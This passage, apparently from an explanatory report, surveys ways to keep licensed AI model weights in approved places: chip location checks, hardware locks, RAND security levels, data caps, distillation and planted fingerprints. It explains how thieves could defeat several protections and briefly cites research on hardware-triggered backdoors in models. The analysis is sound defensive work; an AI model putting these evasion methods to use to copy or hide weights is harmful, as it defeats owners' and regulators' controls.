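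Even a low error rate would produce many false alarms. Suppose 100,000 chips are checked each day and one in a thousand fails for an innocent reason. BIS, which Transformer describes as extremely short of resources, would then get 100 false alarms a day. Waiting until a chip has failed several days in a row would remove many of them, but a broken cable can make every chip in a building fail for a week. A failed check is best treated as a reason to ask questions. IAPS similarly suggested in 2024 that regulators use location data to decide where to focus their investigations.

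Lawful buyers also worry about cost. Industry bodies told a House committee in July 2025 that the requirements were burdensome and might not achieve their goals. IAPS researchers estimated that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million, and that landmark servers covering a million chips would cost at most about $12.50 per chip per year. Nvidia charges nothing for Fleet Intelligence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that location reports could reduce the compliance burden, because owners could use them to prove that nobody has diverted their chips. Checks are expensive at sites with no network, where a person has to visit.

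The hardest dispute is over trust. In 2025 Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and the company replied that its chips contain no back doors or kill switches. American critics of the bill fear that foreign buyers will see tracked chips as compromised and turn to Huawei. A delay check needs very little access. The chip signs a random number, and the server receives neither the data the chip is processing nor its exact position.

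CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* goes further and says that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. But the passage it quotes only bars reading the bill as *requiring* a mechanism that would hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or a *geofence*, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. A chip maker could still add one voluntarily, and a later Congress could still demand one. The bill also directs the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, and IAPS itself suggested in 2024 that regulators might one day remotely lock down chips in restricted places. Foreign buyers therefore have some grounds to suspect that location reports are a first step toward such controls.

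The dispute is milder for a model licence, because after a failed check the bank loses one model but can still use its chips for everything else.

### Sending an inspector

A visit can confirm that the machines are in the building named in the licence, which a signal can't do. An inspector can read serial numbers, check seals and ask about any missing racks. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes visits as effective but too costly for routine use, and recommends reserving them for high-risk exports.

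Site visits can also fail to establish where chips are. Huang told senators that Nvidia had looked at a data centre in Malaysia used by Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore. According to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*, Nvidia suspended shipments to Megaspeed after it wasn't allowed to open certain boxes at one site. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes buyers who show inspectors non-working replica servers and send the real chips elsewhere. Servers can also be moved after an inspection. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said that servers reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia late in 2025.

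Chips can also be diverted before they reach their destination. Reuters' *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reports that US authorities have hidden trackers in shipments of AI servers, usually in the packaging. A tracker in the packaging can't locate the server after someone unpacks it.

| Method | What it can establish | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | A particular chip was near a known server at one moment | The operator extracts the chip's key, or the chip is offline |
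| Visit | Machines are in the named building that day | The operator shows replicas, refuses access or moves the machines later |
| Video walkthrough | Whatever the camera shows | The operator stages the scene or generates it with AI |
| Company's signed statement | Who is legally responsible | The company lies |

A study by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the costs and benefits of the two strongest methods, delay checks and physical inspections. It found delay checks more cost-effective and recommended supplementing them with a small number of inspections. The two methods complement each other fairly well. An inspector who asks each chip to sign a nonce would expose a replica in seconds, and a daily delay check would show that something had changed since the inspector's visit.

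For the Frankfurt bank, the owner could require a daily check against servers in Germany and one visit a year. The owner probably wouldn't notice if the bank moved its chips across the city between visits, but would know within a day if it moved them to another continent.

### Connecting the place to the model

A chip's location does not reveal which model it runs. Nvidia's description of Fleet Intelligence includes checks on the GPU's authenticity, firmware and health, but none on what the customer has loaded. A regulator could confirm that all 32 of the bank's chips are in Frankfurt without knowing whether they hold the licensed model, a stolen one or none.

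The key broker has the opposite limitation. It can identify the model it released a key for, but none of the grounds for refusing a key in Nvidia's reference architecture concerns location. If the owner hasn't listed the approved chips by identity, the bank could pass both checks by leaving its registered chips answering nonces in Frankfurt and starting the licensed model on other genuine chips in another country.

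Listing the chips closes most of that gap, because the landmark and the broker then refer to the same hardware. A tighter design would use a single piece of evidence to prove both location and software. The protected environment could sign the landmark's nonce with a private key whose public half is in its attestation evidence, like the one it uses to receive the model's decryption key. A quick reply would show that the environment running the approved software was near the landmark, and the broker would release the model's key only after the landmark confirmed this.

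Leases would keep the location checks up to date. Moving a machine means switching it off, which wipes the decrypted weights from its memory, so the copy needs a new key wherever it starts again. If every launch and renewal required a new location check, a bank on 24-hour leases would have to prove its location at least once a day. The drawback is that a failed landmark, like a failed broker, would now stop an honest bank's model.

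No product described here works this way yet, although the components exist. The combined check would also cover only machines that request a key, so it would miss a machine running weights that a customer had already decrypted and copied. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes collecting tamper-resistant evidence of what a whole cluster is doing, which a verifier can compare with the operator's declared work. It does not address hardware the operator never declared. A machine's location also does not identify its user. A company in a restricted country can rent chips abroad without importing any, which is why US rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 address remote access separately.

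## Weights that work only on a particular chip

Unlike a key broker, a lease or a location check, a hardware lock doesn't need a server to respond while the licence runs, because the owner builds the restriction into the weights before handing over the file. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues introduced the term in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024), with a focus on models that run on a customer's own device, where the owner has to assume that somebody will copy the file.

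Clifford and colleagues assume a thief who has the weights and the architecture but not the authorised hardware. In the Frankfurt example, that describes an outsider who copies the file from a backup, but not the bank, which has all 32 chips. The researchers say that none of their mechanisms provides security on its own, and that a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and access could get around them. They offer the locks as an addition to encryption and trusted execution environments.

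### Training a model to fail in the wrong format

A *soft lock* leaves the weights readable but makes the model slow or inaccurate on other hardware. It works because chips support different shortcuts. Some chips can skip weights that equal zero, so engineers *prune* a model by setting its smallest weights to zero. The share of zeros is the model's *sparsity*. Other chips have circuits for unusual number formats. Only two of the ten AI chips that Clifford and colleagues compared had circuits for 4-bit integers.

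To make the lock, the owner trains the finished model a little further with a modified *loss*, the error score that training tries to reduce:

*T* = *L*(*f*(*x*, *p*₁), *y*) + *λ* × (*ε* − *L*(*f*(*x*, *p*₂), *y*))²

Here *x* is an input, such as a photograph, and *y* is its correct label. *f*(*x*, *p*) is the model's answer after pruning a fraction *p* of its weights, and *L* measures how wrong that answer is. The first term is the ordinary training loss at the authorised sparsity, *p*₁. The second term is smallest when the error at the forbidden sparsity, *p*₂, equals a deliberately high target, *ε*. The number *λ* sets how much the second term counts.

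Clifford and colleagues set *λ* to 1 and *ε* to 5. A model that spreads its guesses evenly over ten categories has an error of about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), so a target of 5 is worse than guessing. The fixed target also keeps training from raising the unauthorised version's error indefinitely and ruining the authorised version.

In the tests, the full model was the authorised version and pruned versions were forbidden. After locking, ResNet18, a small image classifier, sorted pictures into ten categories with 93% accuracy. Pruning a quarter of its weights reduced its accuracy to 10%, no better than chance. The same pruning did not reduce the unlocked model's accuracy.

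The damage is concentrated near the sparsity the owner forbids. An owner who can't predict how a thief will prune the model can forbid 5% sparsity, which also damaged the model at the higher levels that would speed it up. But 5% is the hardest setting to train. ResNet50, a larger classifier, lost 9 and 10 percentage points of accuracy on two of its three tests even in its authorised form. ViT-B, which is larger still, lost no accuracy, perhaps because it has more weights to spare.

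The same method can make a model work badly in a chosen number format. The accuracy of a ResNet18 locked to 16-bit numbers fell from 90% to 28% when the model was converted to 8-bit integers. Locking a model to one 8-bit format and against another failed, because accuracy dropped to 47% in the authorised format and was only 6 points lower in the forbidden one. So the method separates large formats from small ones much better than it separates rival chips that use formats of the same size. A thief with enough ordinary GPUs could run the 16-bit version unmodified.

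An owner might instead make a model work only in a format that few chips support. A thief would then have to *emulate* the format, or imitate it in software. On an Nvidia A6000, emulating 8-bit integers cut the speed at which a small language model read its prompts from 3,505 to 1,865 tokens per second, and emulating sparsity cut it from 4,692 to 2,468. (The sparsity test used a model with 99.5% of its weights at zero, while the accuracy tests pruned between 5% and 75%, so the speed and accuracy results don't describe the same lock.) A thief can make up for the slowdown by buying about twice as many chips. Rare formats also tend to spread as chip makers copy one another.

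Retraining can remove a soft lock if the thief has suitable data. At 50% sparsity, about five passes through the data restored most of the accuracy. At 5% and 25%, retraining never restored the classifiers to the accuracy of an unlocked model. Adding random noise to the weights takes much less computation. It undid some locks almost entirely and others hardly at all. An owner would have to try these attacks on its own model before relying on the lock.

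Soft locks could also help limit the number of copies. If a registry limits the bank to 32 chips, the bank can cheat by compressing a 16-bit model to 8 bits, which halves its size and lets four copies fit where two did. A lock against 8-bit formats would make the extra copies useless until the bank retrained them.

### Using a chip's quirks as the key

A *hard lock* scrambles the weights with a number taken from the chip, called a device fingerprint. The disk holds only the scrambled file. When the model loads, the machine measures its fingerprint and unscrambles the weights in memory. This slows loading but not the model's answers. Clifford and colleagues considered three sources for the number, which tie the model to very different things.

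The clock fingerprint is the number of clock cycles a GPU takes to run a short program that repeatedly adds numbers, using the fastest of 16 tries. The count was 49a59 in hexadecimal on both an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti and an RTX 8000, because they use the same underlying chip design. The RTX 3090 and the A6000 also shared a value. A model locked this way runs on every GPU of the same family, so a thief can use a stolen copy by buying or renting one of those GPUs.

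The count also changes with the software. An A6000 gave one value under version 11.8 of Nvidia's CUDA software and another under version 12.1. An honest customer who installed that update would be unable to load its model. Some older GPUs didn't give the same count every time.

Rounding errors are the second source. Chips store numbers with limited precision, so the same calculation can come out slightly differently on different hardware. Clifford and colleagues ran numbers through a few layers of a neural network and hashed the tiny discrepancies into a fingerprint. Their results don't support their suggestion, made at one point in the paper, that this could single out individual devices. GPUs of the same model had the same fingerprint whenever their software matched, and three different Nvidia products (the A40, the RTX A6000 and the RTX 3090 Ti) also shared a fingerprint. The fingerprint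 changed when the researchers moved from version 2.0 to 2.1 of PyTorch, a common machine learning library.

A model's answers can vary with the hardware it runs on, and altering the model can make this effect much larger. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) describes models altered so that chosen inputs get different answers on different hardware. The paper presents this as a way to attack a model's users, but it suggests that an owner could also train a model to depend on one kind of chip.

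The third source does identify a single chip. When a memory chip powers on, each cell settles at 0 or 1, depending on microscopic manufacturing differences. The pattern is nearly the same at every start but different on every chip, and the manufacturer can't reproduce it on purpose. Engineers call such a feature a *physically unclonable function*, or PUF. Earlier researchers had found a usable one in the memory of Nvidia GPUs. An estimated 5% of cells flip between starts, so the system needs an error-correcting method called a *fuzzy extractor* to get the same key each time.

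### Guessing the fingerprint

A thief without the right chip can try every possible fingerprint if there are few enough. The clock count has 20 bits, which allows at most about a million values. The memory pattern yields more than 256 bits, which allows too many values for anyone to search.

The scrambling method affects how long each guess takes. Ordinary encryption has a weakness here. Unscrambling with a wrong key produces evenly distributed random numbers, whereas real weights cluster around zero, so the thief can reject a wrong key with a quick statistical check. Clifford and colleagues tried two remedies:

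- *Shuffling* the weights into an order that depends on the fingerprint. A wrong guess gives the right numbers in the wrong places.
- Converting the weights to an even distribution before encrypting them, and storing the reverse conversion in the open. Any key, right or wrong, then produces something that looks like weights.

Either way, the thief has to run the model to see whether a guess worked. Clifford and colleagues first converted the weights by assuming they followed a bell curve, but a few extreme weights rounded off and came back as infinity, which destroyed the model. They fixed this with a lookup table built from the real weights.

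With every method, ResNet18 scored 95.4% with the correct fingerprint and 10% with any other. Each guess took the thief 0.3 seconds of processor time with plain encryption, 1.3 with the conversion and 2.7 with shuffling. At 1.3 seconds each, trying a million clock counts would take about 16 days on one processor, or a few hours on a hundred. Guesses would take far longer on a large model.

A thief wouldn't need to try a million clock counts. In their longer test, Clifford and colleagues found only ten different counts across about 20 GPU models and several software versions, and anyone can get more by running their published program on a rented GPU. The clock count is therefore more a label for a type of hardware than a secret, and the rounding errors have much the same problem.

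The memory pattern stops a thief who has only the file, but not necessarily a dishonest customer. If ordinary software can read the pattern, the customer can read it too, work out the key and unscramble the weights for use anywhere. The chip is "unclonable", but the number it produces is easy to copy. The customer could also send the owner a made-up pattern, receive weights locked to it, and run them on any number of machines.

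### Two earlier designs

Before Clifford and colleagues' work, *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) proposed the *hardware protected neural network*. The owner trains the model with a secret key, so that the weights give correct answers only on a device that holds the key in trusted hardware. The owner can then post the locked weights publicly. The model works on any device with the same key, and the owner has to plan for the locking during training. Other researchers later extracted such keys piece by piece from large networks and concluded that this style of locking is insecure.

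*DeepAttest* restricts the device instead of the model, so that the device runs only approved models. Chen, Fu and colleagues wanted to protect makers of AI devices from customers who load unapproved models on them. The device maker fine-tunes each approved model so that some of its weights carry a mark specific to the device. A trusted execution environment on the device checks for the mark when a model starts, and again at intervals or when the model's memory changes, and stops any model without it.

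The same team's 2023 retrospective, *Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Systems via Hardware/Software Co-design*, reports that the checks slowed two image models by 0.7% and 1.9%. Accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly. Running a whole model inside the trusted environment was about 12 times slower on average.

DeepAttest doesn't stop a thief from copying an approved model and running it on an ordinary computer, because the marked weights still work there. It could supplement chip licences, which control whether a chip runs but not which models it runs. If the bank's 32 chips accepted only marked models, the bank couldn't use them to run a stolen model without the mark. The method depends on the trusted environment, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that somebody who extracted the secret mark from it could forge approvals.

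### Keys sealed in the customer's device

An owner can get a similar result with conventional encryption by keeping the key in a security chip that never releases it. *On-Device DNN Model Binding with TPM-Backed Selective Layer Encryption*, a December 2025 conference poster by Bang and Lee, does this with a Trusted Platform Module. It encrypts only a few important layers, usually the last one and a block near it, and leaves the rest readable. The device can also be set to withhold the key if somebody has changed its startup software.

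The test used ResNet-18 on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, with a software version of the security chip. With protection, the first load and answer took 127 milliseconds instead of 100, and later answers took no longer than without it. Another device with a copy of the files couldn't decrypt the protected layers.

Bang and Lee acknowledge that an administrator of the authorised device can still copy the weights from memory after the device decrypts them. A thief with only the file can also read every unprotected layer. Training replacements for one or two missing layers could be much cheaper than training the whole model, but Bang and Lee don't test that attack.

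*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes the same kind of binding for whole models on laptops and office workstations. When the customer registers a device, it proves its identity to the model owner's licensing server. The server returns a *licence token* containing the device's identifier and the model's decryption key, which is encrypted so that only that device's secure hardware can recover it. A thief who copies the model file or the token to another machine therefore cannot decrypt the model there. Because the device only has to contact the server once, it can then run the model offline.

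Vinjam presents this design without measurements and has pending patent applications on several parts of the larger system. Their description of the token includes no expiry date, so the owner couldn't withdraw a licence from a laptop that stayed offline. The design would stop customers from sharing files with friends, but because the decrypted weights go to ordinary inference software, it wouldn't stop a capable customer from copying them out of a laptop's memory.

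### A model built into the silicon

Taalas, a Canadian chip designer, builds a model's weights into the chip's circuits, so the customer's machine holds no weights file. Its first chip, the HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B, a downloadable Meta model with 8 billion weights. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas co-founder Ljubisa Bajic reports that the chip generates 17,000 tokens per second for each user, nearly ten times as many as the best alternative. It stores each weight in 3 or 6 bits, which makes its answers somewhat worse than those of the same model on a GPU.

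Taalas calls the HC1 a technology demonstrator, but AMD (2026), which makes processors and GPUs, agreed in August to acquire the company and plans to combine its technology with AMD's own GPUs. The purchase closed on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions, as 박 (2026) reported in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*.

Taalas markets the chips for their speed and low cost. The design would also suit a registry very well, because anyone who wants another copy of the model has to get another chip, so an inspector could count copies by counting chips. The bank couldn't copy the weights from the chip over a network, but the owner and the chip's designer would still have them on their own computers. A laboratory that could examine the chip's metal layers might also recover the weights.

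A chip like this can still be moved. A smuggler who took one abroad would have the model too, and the owner couldn't shut it off without some added control. Mistakes are also hard to fix. Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* explains that Taalas can switch to another model by changing only two of the chip's metal layers, but only before the chip leaves the factory. Customers can add small *adapters*, sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour, but for anything more they have to buy new chips.

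Bajic says it takes two months to go from receiving a model to finished hardware. Willison (2026) noted in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* that the model on the HC1 dates from July 2024, so it was 19 months old when the chip came out. Size also limits the approach, since Kimi K3 has 350 times as many weights as the HC1's model and one copy would need roughly 350 chips at the HC1's density. Taalas planned to put a leading model on a denser second-generation chip this winter.

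The approaches compare as follows.

| Lock | What the model is tied to | Cost to the licensed user | Copier with only the file | Copier who also holds the licensed machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft lock | A number format or sparsity | Usually little accuracy, up to 10 points in the worst tests | Has to retrain, use more chips or accept lower speed | Not stopped |
| Clock count or rounding errors | A group of GPU types and a software version | Longer loading, and a lockout after some updates | Delayed until they find a matching GPU | Not stopped |
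| Memory pattern | One chip | Longer loading, and a new lock if the chip fails | Stopped | Not stopped if software can read the pattern |
| Hardware protected network | Devices holding one key | Special training | Key may be recoverable | Depends on how well the device hides the key |
| DeepAttest | Nothing, since the lock restricts the device | 0.7% to 1.9% more delay | Not stopped | Can copy the model, but can't load unapproved ones |
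| Key in a security chip | One computer | 27 milliseconds on the first load | Stopped, unless they can rebuild the missing layers | Not stopped |
| Licence token | One device | Not measured | Stopped | Probably not stopped |
| Model in silicon | The chip itself | Some accuracy, and no change of model | Has no file to copy at the site | Can move the chip, but needs a laboratory to copy the weights |

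### Adding a lock to a key broker

Nearly every lock in the table fails against a customer who has the licensed machine, because that customer can watch the machine unlock the model. A trusted execution environment makes watching much harder, and Clifford and colleagues name it as the way to extend their methods to stronger attackers. The lock in turn gives the owner some protection if a broker's key leaks.

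Suppose the owner wants both for the Frankfurt bank. When the bank registers its chips, software that has passed attestation reads each chip's memory pattern inside the protected environment and sends it encrypted to the owner. The bank can't see the pattern or invent one. The owner combines the pattern with a secret held by its key broker, hashes the result, and uses the hash as the key for the bank's copy of the weights.

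Each time the bank starts the model, the machine needs both the chip's pattern and the broker's secret to open the weights file. Someone who steals the secret can't open the file on another machine. Leases still work, because the bank can't open the file even on the right machine if the broker refuses to release the secret. Location checks also improve, because the landmark server locates the same chip that the weights depend on.

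The arrangement needs more maintenance than a broker alone. A large model spread over 16 GPUs would need a key built from all 16 patterns, and one failed GPU would stop the instance until the owner issued a new key. With envelope encryption, the owner could lock only the small key that opens the weights, which would be quicker, but anyone who obtained the small key could open the bank's file on any machine.

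Neither measure helps once a thief has read the unscrambled weights out of a running machine. A soft lock still works then, because it is part of the weights. The thief could run the model at full speed on similar chips, but would have trouble shrinking it for cheaper ones. Clifford and colleagues expect owners to use soft and hard locks together, and the owner would apply the soft lock first.

Locking a medium-sized model against 8-bit formats could determine who can use a stolen copy. A model with 120 billion weights takes up about 240 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers and 120 in 8-bit numbers, so only the 8-bit version would fit on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. The lock might keep the model off laptops until somebody with the right data and enough chips retrained it. Nobody knows yet whether the lock would hold at that size, since the models that Clifford and colleagues locked were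 about a thousand times smaller.

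## When a usable copy escapes

A person who gets the decrypted weights out of a protected machine has a copy of the model without its licence information. The owner's broker keeps the count of running copies, the lease holds the expiry date, and the registry names the permitted building, but none of this is stored in the weights.

If somebody smuggled a readable copy out of the Frankfurt bank, it would keep running even if the owner stopped renewing the bank's leases, because it needs no lease. The registry might show nothing wrong until somebody noticed the theft, because the registered machines would still pass attestation and the count would still be two. Of the limits described so far, only a soft lock would stay with the smuggled file.

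### How copies have got out

In January 2024 an unfamiliar model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of one of Mistral's early-access customers had leaked it, as Carl Franzen reported in GamesBeat. Mensch described the file as a compressed, watermarked version of an old model. The leak required no break-in because the customer was entitled to have the file.

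Meta's LLaMA leaked in much the same way. In February 2023 Meta offered the model to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, according to James Vincent's report in The Verge. Every approved researcher received the whole file, so any one of them could leak it. RAND cites both episodes in counting at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

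Neither case involved a break-in. That is weak evidence that intruders have never stolen a leading model, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. Intruders have stolen comparable secrets, and RAND cites the hacking group Lapsus$, which took Microsoft source code. RAND also lists 38 ways to get at model weights, most of which attackers have already used against other targets. These range from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, and one of the cheaper tools is a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

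Most readable copies are in circulation because the developer published them. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how Chinese companies came to publish their models, including Baidu, which had previously kept its models closed. Publishing is lawful, and it also affects the risk from models that stay closed. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google considers what other public models can do when judging the risk of releasing its own. By the same reasoning, a leak does less harm if anyone can already download an equally capable model.

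### How well owners guard the weights

RAND's 2024 study defined five security levels for model weights, based on which attackers each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Limits on who can reach sensitive files, and a log of who did |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers, with monitoring of copies |
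| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard, and two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving users, and eight independent layers |

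The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the two lowest security levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. The first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* came out in 2026.

Licensing makes several of these measures harder. From SL2 upwards, RAND wants all copies kept on a limited number of monitored systems, but an owner with 50 on-premises customers has copies in 50 buildings. Some of RAND's experts also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, and any customer staff who could reach decrypted weights would count towards that number.

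METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds commitments on weight security in the policies of 11 companies. Few of these companies say which RAND level they meet, and the speaker in FAR.AI's talk *Security* notes that the levels are not public. Google comes closest to naming one, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the company's April 2026 policy. Google now sets a level it calls 2+ for models that people could misuse to cause severe harm. This is RAND's SL2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. But the policy also lets Google decide that a different level is adequate, for example if it matches the protection other models of similar ability receive.

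In May 2025 Anthropic said that its measures for its strongest models protected the weights against non-state attackers. These measures included limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve certain actions. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes Anthropic's list of the attackers it intended to stop, which included criminal gangs, corporate espionage teams and ordinary employees but not sophisticated insiders. The post argues that Anthropic probably does not meet this standard. Stopping corporate espionage teams is demanding for a company whose models run on other companies' servers.

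Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that security must now cover insider threats, and that Anthropic recommends the industry guard against everyone up to the chief executive, with RAND's SL4 as the reference. This recommendation does not mean Anthropic has reached SL4 itself. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company thinks it may be unable to meet its higher levels alone. The document also quotes RAND's judgement that strong protection against states needs help from the national security community.

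More capable models are also better at breaking into systems. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observes that hacking ability drove more changes in Anthropic's report than any other subject, including changes to the appendix on weight security, although Anthropic's policy has no formal risk rating for hacking.

None of these standards was written for customer sites such as a bank's server room. A model is only as safe as the weakest site that can decrypt it, so an owner that protects its own data centre at SL3 but licenses the model to customers at SL1 effectively has SL1 security plus trusted execution environments.

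### Slowing the file down

The size of the largest models gives owners one advantage over a thief who works through the network. If the outgoing connection is slow enough, the file takes so long to leave that somebody has time to notice. A file of *S* bytes leaving at *R* bits per second takes

*t* = 8*S* / *R* seconds

because each byte has eight bits. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, or 12.48 trillion bits. At 10 million bits per second (10 Mbit/s), they would take 1.248 million seconds to leave, which is a little over 14 days.

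| Cap on outgoing data | Kimi K3, 1.56 terabytes | Model of 120 billion weights, 120 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Mbit/s | 3.5 hours | 16 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 35 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 14 days | 27 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 144 days | 11 days |

A cap this low is practical because text answers are small. If the Frankfurt bank's two instances together wrote 512 answers at once, each at 20 tokens per second and about four bytes per token, they would send about 0.33 Mbit/s. A 1 Mbit/s cap would leave room for the bank's work, and a thief using only the spare capacity would need about seven months to copy a model the size of Kimi K3. Images, long files and network overhead would add to the legitimate traffic, so a real cap would have to be higher.

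Anthropic introduced a limit of this kind alongside Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). In an explanation reproduced by AI for Less Suffering, the company said it expected to reach a limit low enough that "exfiltrating model weights before being detected is very difficult", even for an attacker who had otherwise broken into its systems. It had evidently not reached that limit in May 2025.

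RAND's experts argued heatedly over these caps. Some called them an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and would harm that work. The calculation explains part of the disagreement. A cap protects a very large model well but a medium-sized one badly, and a company that constantly moves research data out of its data centre needs a higher cap than a company that only sends out answers.

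A cap also doesn't stop a thief who carries the weights out on a drive or uses any other route it doesn't cover. In the bank's building, the bank runs the network and can raise the cap at any time. The owner could build a limit into the approved software. That would protect against a hacker who has taken over one program, but not against one who can bypass the software entirely. AWS is better able to enforce a cap on the equipment it runs at customers' sites.

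### Copying a model by its answers

Distillation doesn't require a copy of the model file, because the copier trains a new model on the original's answers. The new model has its own weights, so its hash matches no registry entry and it can run without a key from a key broker.

Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, give a formula for how many answers are enough, borrowed from the theory of machine learning:

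*N* ≥ *C* × (*d* + log(1/*δ*)) / *ε*²

Here *N* is the number of answers the copier has, *ε* is the average squared error they will tolerate, and *δ* is the chance that the copy is worse than that. The number *d* measures how varied the behaviour of the copier's candidate models can be, and *C* is a constant. Halving the tolerated error takes four times as many answers. The formula assumes that the answers are a fair sample of the model's behaviour and that the copier's candidates include the model itself. That many answers is sufficient, but a copier who only wants a good programmer's assistant can manage with far fewer than one who wants to reproduce everything the model does. Cheng and colleagues conclude that an owner should limit how many answers it sells to any one customer.

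RAND recommends such a limit from SL3 upward, on the number of answers each set of login credentials can obtain. Someone copying the model can get around it by using more accounts. If the model runs on the customer's own machines, its owner may not see the questions. The Frankfurt bank could use its two instances to produce hundreds of millions of tokens of training data a day without breaking any term about copies, chips or location.

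Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all complained about distillation by Chinese startups, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one involved Anthropic's most capable classes of model, Fable and Mythos, and it was illicit distillation. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common distillation is.

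On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters. They are right that it is standard. Developers everywhere use it on their own models, and no law forbids the technique itself. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competitors, so the American complaint is strongest when it concerns broken contracts and false accounts.

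Distillation's effect on the gap between American and Chinese models is harder to establish. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A licence that limits where the weights can be copied and run doesn't prevent distillation, so an owner has to deal with it through account limits, monitoring and contract terms.

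### Fingerprints planted by the owner

Before releasing a model, its owner can fine-tune it to give particular answers to secret questions that no ordinary user would ask. An owner who later suspects that a website is running a stolen copy usually can't see the weights, but can ask the site those questions. If it gives the planted answers, it is probably running the owner's model or something made from it. If each customer's copy has a different set of questions and answers, the owner can also tell which customer the leak came from.

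The evidence gets stronger quickly with the number of questions. Suppose an unrelated model has one chance in a thousand of giving any planted answer by luck. If the owner asks 40 questions and requires five matches, the chance of a false accusation is less than one in a billion. Now suppose the thief has fine-tuned the copy and half of the planted answers have disappeared. The chance of still finding five among the 40 is above 99.99%. With only ten questions it would fall to about 62%. (These figures treat each question as independent, and planted answers may in practice disappear together.)

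Owners therefore need many fingerprints, especially since each question they put to a suspect reveals one. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, added 24,576 fingerprints to a model with 8 billion weights without making it perform worse, and the fingerprints survived ordinary fine-tuning. That is encouraging, but a thief trying to remove them will do more than ordinary fine-tuning. The thief can also filter out strange questions before they reach the model, or compare two customers' copies to find where their answers differ.

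Cheng and colleagues use fingerprints as a fallback. Their more ambitious goal is a downloadable model that works properly only with the owner's permission for each question. The user would send the owner a short code computed from the question, and the owner would return a signed token. Without the token, the model would answer poorly. The owner could therefore count how often any copy was used with permission, wherever it ran.

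If the program simply checks the token and then runs the model, anyone with the file can find the check and delete it. The check has to be so mixed up with the model's calculations that removing it wrecks the model. Cheng and colleagues prove that this is possible if cryptographers can apply an extremely strong form of program scrambling, called *indistinguishability obfuscation*, to the model. Nobody has a practical way of doing that, and Cheng and colleagues expect the full goal to take years of research. They also prove that no such scheme can be perfectly secure against someone with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted answers.

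OML 1.0, the version that has been built, relies on fingerprints and financial penalties, which its developers describe as "next-day security". The model still answers unauthorized users, and the owner catches the violation afterwards. A licensee might, for example, put down a deposit and lose it if a fingerprint turns up in an unauthorized deployment. This could work well for the Frankfurt bank, which is identifiable and has money and a reputation to lose, but not against a thief, who hasn't paid a deposit.

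### Comparing answers statistically

An owner who planted no identifying mark in its model can still compare a service's ordinary answers with the model's own. Language models choose words partly at random, so one answer proves little. With many answers to the same questions from both, the owner can use a statistical test to estimate whether the two sets could have come from the same model.

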